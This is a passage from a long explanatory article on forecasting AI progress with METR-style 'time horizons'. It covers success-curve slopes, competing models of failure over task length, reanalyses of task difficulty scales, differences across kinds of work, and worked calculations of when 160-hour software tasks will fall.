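| 1 hour | 59% | 67% | 58% | 66% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 60% | 51% | 60% |
| 100 hours | 48% | 52% | 44% | 54% |

Newer models gained 8 or 9 percentage points at every task length. Larger models gained about 10 points on ten-minute tasks but only about 5 on hundred-hour tasks.

Model size and release date therefore affect success differently. With release date held fixed, the coefficients imply that moving from a small model to a large one is equivalent to roughly a year of progress on ten-minute tasks and about four months on hundred-hour tasks. If size and release date had the same effect, the number of months would be the same for every task. A forecaster who compared small and large models released on the same day would conclude that performance on long tasks hardly improves, and would underestimate how well next year's models will do on them.

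Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine short steps, which increasing a network's size does not provide. If so, the finding is a reason for caution about forecasts from scaling laws, because these often fit their curves to models that differ mainly in size.

### Steep curves and flat curves

On a steep success curve, a parallel shift changes only a narrow band of tasks at any one time (a "crashing wave"), while on a flat curve the same shift raises success a little at nearly every task length with each generation (a "rising tide").

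For example, if a model completes 60% of tasks of some length, the 0.27 slope that Mertens and colleagues found implies that it would complete 53% of tasks ten times as long. With the 1.08 slope they obtained from METR's tasks, it would complete 34%. Single models in METR's data have steeper slopes, from 1.6 to 2.6 per tenfold increase in task length, probably because the 1.08 comes from pooling weak and strong models, which flattens the average curve.

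When a success curve is flat, time horizons are a poor guide to reliability. With a slope of 0.27, the 80% horizon is more than 100,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon. The best models in the study completed most tasks that take an hour or two, but their 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes. The researchers therefore also report how fast the failure rate fell. For the best models, it halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length.

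If the curve keeps moving at this pace without changing slope, they expect the best models to produce acceptable answers to 88–97% of these tasks by 2030, and superior answers to 78–91%. They regard these figures as an upper bound because growth in training compute may slow.

#### Why the slope differs from METR's

Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap. One is that METR's suite includes tasks that take a few seconds, which models almost always complete, and their own suite does not. But removing the shortest tasks from METR's data lowered the slope only from 1.08 to 0.99.

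Errors in human times also flatten a curve, and the workers estimated times from a short description. In simulations, however, the researchers needed a typical error of a factor of 5.5 to flatten METR's slope to match theirs. Barry's measurements suggest that METR's expert estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about two. Errors may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Pooling the models does not explain the gap either, since nearly all the individual models had flat curves too.

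They favour the kind of task as the explanation. METR's tasks mostly have a definite right result, and one mistake can ruin it. A worker judging a memo or a lesson plan can accept many different answers, including imperfect ones. The format may add to this effect. Even when an assignment would take a person a week, the model receives it as a paragraph with all the necessary information and answers in a few hundred words. The model may therefore face far fewer dependent steps than the human time suggests.

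The slope also varied between occupations. In 11 of 22 job families, success fell clearly with task length, by between 0.14 and 0.39 per tenfold increase. In the other 11, the researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero. A different mix of tasks can therefore change the slope even if the models stay the same, so a forecaster testing whether the slope has changed needs to keep the mix constant.

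### The argument that slopes are flattening

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the slopes in METR's data have been changing. It compares AI models with the people METR timed, who also failed more often on longer tasks. The human success curve is flatter than a typical model's, with a slope of 0.38 per doubling of human time. Models do better than these people on short tasks and worse on long ones. The post takes the length at which the two curves meet as a human-relative horizon:

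log₂(human-relative horizon) = (model's ability − human ability) ÷ (model's slope − human slope)

GPT-5's human-relative horizon was about 4.5 hours, and its 50% horizon was 2.3 hours. Across models, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If models' slopes keep falling towards the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the human-relative horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. At that point, the model would be at least as reliable as METR's human testers at every task length. A curve that becomes infinite at a finite date fitted the human-relative horizons much better than exponential growth did, and put that date in September 2026.

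The results for Claude Opus 4.5 then seemed to confirm the argument. Its fitted slope was 0.40, and its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, up from 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The author warned against taking the larger number literally, because a tiny error in either slope changes it enormously.

Flattening could speed up ordinary time horizons as well. Suppose a model's success on one-minute tasks stays at 95%, which is log-odds of about 3, while its slope per doubling falls in equal steps:

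| Slope | 50% horizon | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 hour | – |
| 0.4 | 3 hours | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 17 hours | 5.7 times |
| 0.2 | 546 hours | 32 times |

Horizons then grow faster than exponentially even though the model gets no better at one-minute tasks. Accelerating ability could also make horizons grow faster than exponentially, even if the slope stayed the same.

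#### Replies and later data

One objection is that the human curve is fitted to results METR considers a weak baseline, because it did not give people enough incentive to finish long tasks. The curve gives people a 22% chance of completing sixteen-hour tasks. If better-motivated people would complete half of them, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon falls from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, slightly below the 39 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The author agreed that better human data are needed but noted that the projected date for AI to overtake people moves only to December 2026.

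A commenter disputed the trend in the slopes. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon depends only on the slope, and it rises as the curve flattens. Among OpenAI's models, this ratio was 5.5 for GPT-4, 6.8 for o1, 4.4 for o3 and 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with no clear trend. The author replied that a regression on OpenAI's models did find flattening, with a p-value of about 0.04. Across all developers, however, the trend was statistically significant only with Opus 4.5 included, whose ratio was 10.6.

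That single result is fragile, because Opus 4.5's horizon was very uncertain and METR's software still penalised steep slopes at the time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the curves without that penalty, excluding tasks that a model had attempted only once, and found a ratio of 4.0 for Opus 4.5 on the same suite.

Zhao's slopes also give ratios for later models and for METR's enlarged suite, version 1.1:

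| Model | Ratio, original suite | Ratio, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 9.8 |

The second column allows a rough version of the comparison for later models. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six in 2025. A forecaster who assumed that range and knew each model's 50% horizon would have been right about the first four models but would have overestimated the reliability of the last three. On its face, this is evidence that the success curves are flattening.

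The table also gives a reason for doubt, because each of the first four models has a higher ratio on version 1.1 than on the original suite. For GPT-5, changing the tasks raised the ratio from 3.5 to 5.7, which is about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 on version 1.1.

The three models with the flattest curves also have the longest horizons, so their horizons are closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted curve most for such models, because version 1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours and the models therefore have few failures on long tasks to offset them. When Barry altered the record for Opus 4.6 so that it had no failures on tasks under 15 minutes, the ratio fell from about 10 to between 4 and 5.

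The apparent drift could therefore arise even if the true curve only shifts. If every model fails 1% of trivial tasks for reasons unrelated to length, those failures have more influence on the fit as models improve and more of the suite becomes trivial, so the fitted logistic curve becomes flatter with each generation. Only tasks well beyond the newest models' horizons can distinguish this effect from real flattening. Until there are results on such tasks, the shared slope is the better central assumption for software tasks. A forecaster who needs 80% success should also calculate the date with a gap of about tenfold between the two horizons.

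### What would keep the slope fixed

A slope that has stayed the same for several model generations is easier to extrapolate if there is a reason it stayed the same. Several simple accounts of why models fail on long tasks imply an exact parallel shift, but they imply different curve shapes.

#### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that a model has the same small chance of fatal failure in every minute of human time. Completing a task means surviving all its minutes, as a radioactive atom survives until it decays. If the failure rate is λ per minute, then

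probability of success = e^(−λ × human time)

Setting this equal to p and solving for human time gives

p-horizon = −ln(p) ÷ λ

Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate, so the curve shifts without changing shape. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) = 0.32, whatever the model's failure rate. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a model with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

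The measured ratios are lower than the 0.32 that a constant failure rate predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. The range that Kwa and colleagues report corresponds to ratios of 0.17 to 0.25, and the newest models in Zhao's analysis have ratios between 0.10 and 0.14. Ord considered 0.25 close enough to 0.32, given the noise, but nearly all the measurements fall below 0.32, so real success curves are flatter than predicted.

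Ord noted that this may be because some tasks are riskier per minute than others. Suppose a model has a half-life of 15 minutes on half the tasks and 4 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 45 minutes and its 80% horizon is 10 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Each kind of task follows Ord's rule exactly, but the combined curve has about the slope METR measures.

#### Task length as a chess rating

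In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Hilton starts from the idea that longer tasks are more likely to contain one especially hard step. Bradley–Terry chess ratings give each player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Hilton treats an attempt at a task as such a game between the model and the task.

Imagine that the model draws some number of random values, the task draws another number of values from the same distribution, and the side with the highest value wins. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so

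probability of success = model's draws ÷ (model's draws + task's draws)

log-odds of success = ln(model's draws) − ln(task's draws)

If the task's number of draws is proportional to human time, the success curve is exactly METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1 per natural-log unit. A better model has more draws, which shifts the curve without changing its slope, so the 80% horizon is always a quarter of the 50% horizon.

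The prediction fits METR's original data fairly well. The slopes for 14 models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lie between 0.71 and 1.13, with no obvious trend over time. Most are slightly below 1, as Hilton expected, because errors in human times flatten the curve. The slope for people is 0.56.

Hilton points out that a constant failure rate leaves out a model's ability to recover from small errors, while the rating account leaves out failures on steps other than the hardest. Ord replied that a more natural account would require the model to pass every one of a series of challenges of varying difficulty, and described the constant failure rate as a first approximation for other accounts to improve on.

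#### A failure rate that changes during the task

Hamilton (2026) tried an account with one more number, the Weibull curve from survival analysis:

probability of success = e^(−(human time ÷ s)^k)

The scale s sets how long the model lasts before failing, and the shape k sets how its risk of failure changes during the task. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's account. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so the longer a model has worked without failing, the more likely it is to get through the next minute.

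Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. The ratio of the two horizons is now 0.32^(1/k), or 0.15 to 0.28 for the models, which covers the range that Kwa and colleagues measured. The curve shifts in parallel if successive models have the same k and differ only in s. Hamilton found that more capable models lasted longer but had no consistent difference in k, though the estimates were noisy.

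The Weibull curve fitted better than the logistic for 7 of 14 models and worse for the other 7, so METR's data are not enough to choose between them. The choice hardly affects horizons between 20% and 80% success, but at 99.9% the Weibull horizon is at least ten times shorter than the logistic one.

Hamilton's analysis persuaded Ord in February 2026 to abandon the assumption of a constant failure rate and conclude that the rate falls during a task. Zhao showed that success curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can look like a single falling rate, as in the example with two half-lives.

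Repeated attempts at the same task help show how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for a model. Suppose a model succeeds in half of its attempts at three-hour tasks. Two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time if the tasks are equally hard for it, but half the time if it always completes half of them and never completes the rest. Using this difference, Zhao found signs that the failure rate rises during a task for the five strongest models on METR's original suite. On version 1.1, the result disappeared for tasks with measured human times, and it depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. The result could also mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time.

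The slope therefore reflects the mix of tasks as well as how failures accumulate, and the curve shifts in parallel only if progress is even across that mix. In the example with two half-lives, doubling both doubles every horizon. If the longer half-life instead rises from 4 hours to 16 while the shorter one stays at 15 minutes, the 50% horizon grows from 45 minutes to 66, but the 80% horizon stays at or below about 11 minutes. The curve becomes flatter because the model improved on only one kind of task.

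## Testing whether one scale of difficulty fits all tasks and models

When a model improves on one kind of task but not another, its success curve changes slope, but the difficulty scale itself may also be at fault. Forecasters usually place every task on a single scale, human time, which can fail in several ways. A doubling of human time may add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. An hour of driving may be harder for AI than an hour of programming. Different tasks may also be hard for different models. A forecaster can relabel the scale to correct for uneven steps, or for a constant gap between two kinds of work, but not for cases where one task is harder than another for some models and easier for others.

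### Uneven steps in human time

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian published a reanalysis of METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. Their baseline was the straight-line success curve with one slope for all models, which assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They compared it with two alternatives. The simpler one, a curved fit, is

log-odds of success = ability − slope × f(log₂ human time)

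The function f converts human time into difficulty. It can rise faster at some task lengths than at others but can never fall, and it is the same for every model. Barry had earlier given each model its own flexible curve, which did not beat the baseline, probably because a single model has too few results to determine a curve.

The other alternative, a task-level fit, also gives each task its own difficulty:

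difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + family deviation + task deviation

log-odds of success = ability − slope × difficulty

Two tasks of the same length can now differ in difficulty, and tasks in the same family tend to differ from the average in the same direction. This is a Rasch model in which human time and task family help predict difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian obtain a success curve by averaging over the range of difficulties at each task length.

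The task-level fit also accounts for how a model's repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same outcome. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of attempts are all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent and the baseline's probabilities were right. Eight identical results on one task are therefore weaker evidence than eight results on different tasks, so the fit gives them less weight.

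To compare the fits, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They used four scores. The log score and the squared error measure the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, and the other two measure the accuracy of the 50% and 80% time horizons directly. For a 50% horizon, a failure on a task shorter than the horizon counts against the horizon as much as a success on a longer task. For an 80% horizon, the failure counts four times as much as the success. Each score is calculated with three ways of weighting tasks and families, giving 12 measures.

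Both alternatives beat the baseline on all 12. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and some of their new 50% horizons lie outside METR's published 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the three fits are nearly the same. The differences for most individual models are too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the new fits comes from all 26 models together.

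The improvement comes from the stretch between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where f is nearly flat. This makes raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Elsewhere f is close to a straight line.

#### Two plots for checking a scale

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two plots alongside any set of time horizons. One shows each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, with f drawn through the points. For comparison, they add a line with the slope at which human time would explain half the variation in difficulty. Where f is at least as steep as this line, human time is a good guide to difficulty. On METR's tasks, human time is a good guide overall, but not between 2 and 30 minutes. If tasks vary widely in difficulty where f is flat, some other attribute might predict their difficulty better.

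The other plot shows the predicted log-odds of success at seven fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, for models in order of release. Each length is about four times the one before, so the seven lines would be evenly spaced if each fourfold increase made tasks harder by the same amount. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes nearly touch, so a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better at every task length than one with a 4-minute horizon. This problem can't show up in the baseline, because its formula spaces the lines evenly whatever the data.

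#### Why METR's chart hardly changes

The flaw in the scale has little effect on METR's trend. Nguyen and Fithian took the ability scores from their task-level fit, rescaled them linearly and compared them with the logarithms of METR's horizons. The two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons matched these ability scores more closely than they matched the horizons from the same fit.

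The formulas for a 50% horizon explain this:

baseline: log₂(horizon) = ability ÷ slope

task-level fit: f(log₂(horizon)) = ability ÷ slope

In the baseline, the logarithm of the horizon is ability in different units. A model's ability estimate depends on its results on every task, and the flat stretch is only one part of the suite. Forcing a straight line through that stretch therefore barely changes the ability estimates, but it does change the task length that each ability corresponds to. METR's chart is close to a chart of ability with some wrong labels in minutes.

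This is mostly good for forecasters, because they extend the trend in ability. It also means the flat stretch cannot explain the speed-up since 2024 on METR's chart, because the same speed-up appears in the ability scores.

Another unevenness in the suite might explain it. The shortest tasks are single steps, while the longer ones chain many steps. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 99% to 99.5%, its log-odds of success rise by 0.7 on a single step, but by almost 1.0 on a chain of 100 steps that must all succeed. Steady progress per step would then seem to speed up once models had mastered the single steps and their scores depended on the chains. Models' raw scores on the suite did begin to rise faster at about that point, but the timing could be a coincidence, since developers introduced reasoning models in the same period.

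The larger risk is with tasks longer than 30 hours, the length of the longest task tested, because there are no results from which to estimate f. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for these tasks, and think another flat or steep stretch is quite plausible. A working month of 167 hours is 2.5 doublings above 30 hours, which takes 9 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. That wait would be 4.5 months if each doubling beyond 30 hours adds half as much difficulty as before, and 18 months if it adds twice as much.

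Nguyen and Fithian also assume that the tasks represent real work, that one ability value per model and one difficulty value per task are enough to predict a result, and that human time means the same thing for every task. The last assumption may fail even within METR's own suite if, as ErnestScribbler suspects, METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. It is even less likely to hold when the tasks come from different fields.

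### Different kinds of work

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons for other kinds of task from nine existing benchmarks. Most of these publish only an overall score for each model, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. METR therefore assumed the average slope from its own suite, about 0.6 per doubling of human time, and found the horizon that would produce the observed score. On METR's own tasks, the resulting estimates were usually within 25% of those from the full method and always within a factor of two.

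Many of the human times were rough estimates. Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems from a competition mathematics set and got 24 right. For programming puzzles, Kwa used a rule of thumb of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard puzzles. For Tesla's driving software, METR converted the distance between driver interventions into minutes, and counted an hour without an intervention as success at an hour-long task.

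| Kind of task | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics, programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or using websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | – | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | length is a poor measure | – |

One scale of difficulty fits mathematics, science questions and programming fairly well, because a task that takes a person an hour is roughly as hard for AI in any of the three. On a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, AI's time horizon doubled about every 3 months.

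Computer-use tasks are much harder for AI than the time they take people would suggest, but a forecaster can correct for that. METR estimated that AI was about two years further behind on these tasks than on programming. At one doubling of task length every four months, two years is six doublings, or a factor of 64, which agrees with the measured gap. If the doubling times for the two kinds of task stay equal, the forecaster can take the date for a programming task of the same length and add two years.

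The correction might not last, though. OSWorld reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of failures on its benchmark, where models work from images of the screen. Better clicking could close much of that gap in one model generation. It might not help on WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying structure but had similarly short horizons.

A fixed correction doesn't work for driving, because the doubling time is different. In 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold while Tesla's only doubles, so the ratio between them grows 16-fold. This shows that a forecaster can't apply software's doubling time to an unrelated field. It doesn't show that a single model's abilities are improving at different rates, because the comparison involves two separate AI systems. The 20-month doubling time may be wrong even for driving, since drivers may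 switch the software on only where they expect it to work, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla.

#### When length doesn't predict failure

The method fails for videos, whatever the horizon or doubling time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this figure means little because a person can skip most of the footage.

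METR checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect of video length. It ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered success by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 2.1 to a rise of 0.3. METR's explanation is that the model still has to find and combine only a few moments in a longer video, so the number of steps that can go wrong hardly changes.

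METR therefore set a minimum slope of 0.25 per doubling of length, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by at least 1.28. It dropped a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the models tested on it fell below that minimum. A forecaster can apply the same test before using any measure of difficulty. One passing result is not enough, because the relationship between difficulty and failure can weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, length seemed to matter for GPT-4 Turbo but hardly at all for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

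Comparisons between benchmarks also depend on whose completion times are used to measure difficulty. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to machine-learning problems and uses a language model to estimate how long a median AI researcher would take without AI help. METR timed professional contractors and let those working on RE-Bench use language models. People finish sooner with AI help, which shortens the horizon of any model that METR tests. Part of a gap between two benchmarks may therefore come from differences in the people's skills and the help they had.

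#### Work that needs judgement

All these benchmarks have checkable answers, and developers train their models heavily on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the three measures on which it found a speed-up consist mainly of programming and mathematics. Progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to verify.

The tests of judgement in METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues suggest that the time a task takes humans can greatly understate its difficulty for models. Recent models have horizons of about a working week on METR's other tasks. If designing an evaluation takes a researcher a day or two, we would expect these models to usually succeed based on human time alone, but Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

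A forecaster can't convert this result into a delay in months, as one can for computer use, because every model failed, which sets only a lower limit on the difficulty. Models' judgement might be one year behind their programming, or ten. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but that task is more promising for forecasts because evaluators can measure the gap and track whether it shrinks.

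The choice of benchmarks probably makes the scale look more uniform than it is. METR notes that researchers may favour fields in which they expect progress soon, and that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear. For a task outside the tested fields, the spread in METR's table is a better guide to the forecast's uncertainty than the confidence interval around any one trend.

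### Whether models find the same tasks hard

Even within one field, tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a given model. A forecaster needs to know whether they differ in the same way for every model. Suppose two models each complete half of a set of four tasks that take people two hours each. If both models complete A and B and fail at C and D, then C and D are harder than their human times suggest, and the analyst can move them up the scale and still use one scale for all four tasks. If one model completes A and B and the other completes C and D, no single ranking of the tasks by difficulty fits both models.

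Nguyen and Fithian found a high share of all-or-nothing results, which is compatible with either pattern. The strengths and weaknesses shared by the Claude models are more direct evidence of disagreement, as is the finding that multidimensional IRT predicted held-out scores better with four abilities than with one.

A researcher using METR's data tried to find out what makes some tasks harder or easier for AI than the time humans take on them would suggest. GPT-5.4 explored each HCAST and RE-Bench task in its working environment and graded it on about 25 attributes, mostly with a yes or no. The attributes included whether a model can check its own score with little effort, whether the task resembles common training tasks and whether it needs new ideas. The researcher compared these grades with the gap between actual success and the success predicted from METR's fitted curves, averaged over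 four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

The analysis found almost nothing. The three attributes the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect went in the wrong direction. On a longer list, the only statistically significant attribute was whether a model could solve the task by combining methods it had already learned, and it was barely significant, on one of three measures.

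This null result is weak evidence that tasks of equal length are alike. METR's tasks are nearly all software problems that a program can score, so they leave out most of the variety that might matter. Errors in human times add noise, as does the rule that a model scores zero if it cheats, even on a task it could have done honestly. The researcher still believes that models do better on tasks close to their training and on tasks where they can improve a solution in small steps.

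Averaging across models also limits what the analysis can show about a single scale, because opposite errors cancel. If Opus 4.6 does 40 points better than predicted on a task and GPT-5.2 does 40 points worse, their average error is zero. The method can find tasks that are unexpectedly hard or easy for all four models, which a corrected scale could accommodate, but it would miss differences between models that such a scale cannot capture. To find those, an analyst would have to give each task its own difficulty first, then check whether the remaining errors follow a pattern by developer or model generation.

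#### Easy for people, hard for models

Another approach is to look for tasks that AI models fail even though, judging by how long the tasks take people, the models should almost always succeed. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's single scale, average people at first scored above experts because common-sense puzzles that are easy for people were so hard for AI.

As horizons grow, failures on short and easy tasks should become very rare. Suppose a question takes a person one minute, and a model has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The question is 9.9 doublings below the horizon, so the success curve predicts a failure rate of about 0.3%. If the model failed 3% of the time on such questions, a forecaster could not assume that a model that completes long tasks will also succeed at every short one.

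Repeated attempts would show whether these failures were random or always on the same questions. If the model always failed the same 3% of questions, it would answer the other 97% correctly ten times in a row. If it failed at random 3% of the time, it would answer only 74% of the questions correctly all ten times. A success curve that rises to 100% for easy tasks cannot represent such failures, so a forecaster who needs near-perfect reliability should measure them separately.

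On a single scale, anything that raises a model's ability should raise its log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. The evidence against a single scale would therefore be stronger if most of the failures were on questions about images and longer reasoning helped the model only with text. Testing the newer model on a harder visual question then couldn't substitute for testing an older model, because some of the newer model's improvements would have no effect on that question.

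### What other measures of difficulty would cost

The simplest remedy is to forecast ability without converting it to hours. This preserves almost all of the trend, as the near-perfect match with METR's chart shows. The forecaster can then predict when models will reach a given score, but predicting when they will complete a given job also requires the job's difficulty on the same scale. If no model has ever succeeded at the job, only an outside measure such as human time can provide that difficulty.

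Forecasters can keep hours as the measure of difficulty by using a separate time horizon for each kind of work. Each field then needs its own tasks, timed with people of comparable skill, and enough results to estimate its own doubling time. The forecaster must also decide which field the target task belongs to. Models could not do a job that mixes programming with operating a computer by sight until they had both skills. If the two parts fail independently, the success rate for the whole job would be lower than for either part alone.

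#### A set of attributes

Some forecasters would describe each task by several attributes in addition to human time. Candidates include the cost of the labour, the calendar time similar jobs take, what a buyer would pay for the result, and how much information a person must supply when doing the task with an AI. An attribute is useful in a forecast only if it can be measured before any model can do the task and its trend is steady. Together, the attributes must account for most of what makes tasks hard.

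Testing more attributes requires more tasks. METR's version 1.1 has 162 tasks outside the very short ones, and many of them are variants within a family. If an analyst tests 25 irrelevant attributes at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone will make one or two look significant on average. A plausible attribute can also turn out to be useless, as price did for freelance programming jobs.

The forecaster would also lose a way to check whether a benchmark's tasks are typical. Most people know roughly how long the jobs in their workplace take, but they have no similar feel for a description made up of eight numbers. Each attribute would also need its own trend, and errors in these trends would add to the uncertainty of the forecast date.

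#### The combined cost of people and AI

One alternative to human time as a measure of difficulty is the cost of completing a task with whatever mix of human and AI labour people would normally use. The analyst multiplies the hours worked by the hourly wage and adds the bill for running the AI. This works better than human time in some cases, because an expert's hour counts for more than a beginner's and the work of several people, including handovers and review, adds up to one figure.

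Measuring cost is also more practical because it lets people work as they normally do. Many programmers no longer want to do long jobs without AI, so unaided human times are hard to collect. MirrorCode, a recent software benchmark, could not obtain any.

The drawback is that the cost of a task falls as AI improves. Suppose an engineer who earns $100 an hour finishes a job in 2026 with 8 hours of work and $200 of AI use, for a total of $1,000. A year later, better AI reduces this to 3 hours and $100, or $400, so the job's measured difficulty has fallen by 60%. If a model completes the job half the time in both years, its horizon would fall from $1,000 to $400 even though the model had not gotten worse. A trend in these horizons would therefore understate progress, especially when AI is improving fastest.

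Analysts could avoid this by fixing the costs at one date for each basket of tasks, for example mid-2026 for one basket and early 2027 for another. Difficulty would then stay constant within a basket, and a harder task could again substitute for an older model. But each basket would have its own unit of difficulty, so analysts would have to test some models on both baskets to join the results into one series. They would also have to pay people to do long jobs for each new basket.

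## Calculating when a hard task will fall

The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of its difficulty, but it has the longest record, and a forecaster needs only two numbers to turn that record into a date. The forecast below covers software tasks that would take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks. It estimates when the best models will complete half of them and when they will complete 80%.

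### From a horizon to a date

If the time horizon doubles at a steady pace, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to come:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(task length ÷ current horizon)

The calculation must use the current horizon for the success rate being forecast. Faisal, citing METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, reports a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If that week is 40 hours and the horizon is for 50% success, METR's usual headline figure, the 160-hour tasks are four times as long. That is two doublings, so the wait is 2 × 3.6 = 7.2 months. The best models would then complete half of these tasks by late June 2027, counting from the update on 20 November 2026.

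The date for 80% success depends on the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. This ratio was usually four to six in METR's earlier results, but about ten for Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives forecasts for ratios of five and ten. For comparison, the last two rows start from Opus 4.6's own horizons in February 2026 and use a doubling time of four months.

| Starting point | Success rate | Horizon | Doublings needed | Wait | Date |
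|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 40 h | 2.0 | 7 months | June 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fivefold gap | 80% | 8 h | 4.3 | 16 months | March 2028 |
| GPT-6 Astra, tenfold gap | 80% | 4 h | 5.3 | 19 months | June 2028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 12 h | 3.7 | 15 months | May 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 1 h 10 min | 7.1 | 28 months | June 2028 |

The forecasts from the two models agree to within a few months, even though METR changed many of its tasks in between. Strictly, the wait should start at a model's release, so the dates forecast from Astra are too late by however long METR took to publish Astra's horizon.

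### How long one task takes to fall

A model's chance of success on a hard task rises gradually. With a fivefold gap between the two horizons, Astra already has about a 23% chance on a 160-hour task, based on the success curve. The crossing time is the number of months success on a fixed task takes to rise from 20% to 80%, and it can be calculated from the two horizons and the doubling time.

When a model completes a task 20% of the time, the task's length equals the model's 20% horizon. The log-odds of 20% and 80% are −1.39 and +1.39, equally far from zero. On a logistic curve, the 20% horizon is therefore as many doublings above the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is below it. The 80% horizon has to cover both distances before it reaches the task. If successive curves are parallel, every horizon doubles at the same pace, and

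crossing time = 2 × doubling time × log₂(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's two horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. The ratio is 5.5, or 2.45 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the crossing time is 2 × 3.6 × 2.45, or about 18 months. With Opus 4.6's larger gap it is about two years. The factor of 2 relies on the symmetry of the logistic curve. Under Ord's constant failure rate, the formula would overstate the crossing time by about 15%.

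For the ordinary job tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, the doubling time is 2.7 months and the slope is 0.27 in log-odds per tenfold increase in human time, or 0.081 per doubling. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39 ÷ 0.081 = 17 doublings below the 50% horizon. A single task takes 2 × 2.7 × 17 = 92 months, or more than seven years, to go from 20% to 80% success. That is about five times as long as on METR's tasks, even though the horizon doubles faster.

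A forecaster can get the same crossing time without horizons by dividing 2.77 by the monthly rise in log-odds. This works because the doubling time is the slope divided by the monthly rise in ability, so the slope cancels out. For the job tasks, log-odds rise by about 0.03 a month. An employer who wants to know when models will do a particular job reliably should ask for the monthly rise in log-odds before the doubling time.

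### Errors in the two inputs

If the errors in the starting horizon and the doubling time are independent, the standard error of the wait is roughly

√[(doublings needed × error in doubling time)² + (doubling time × error in doublings needed)²]

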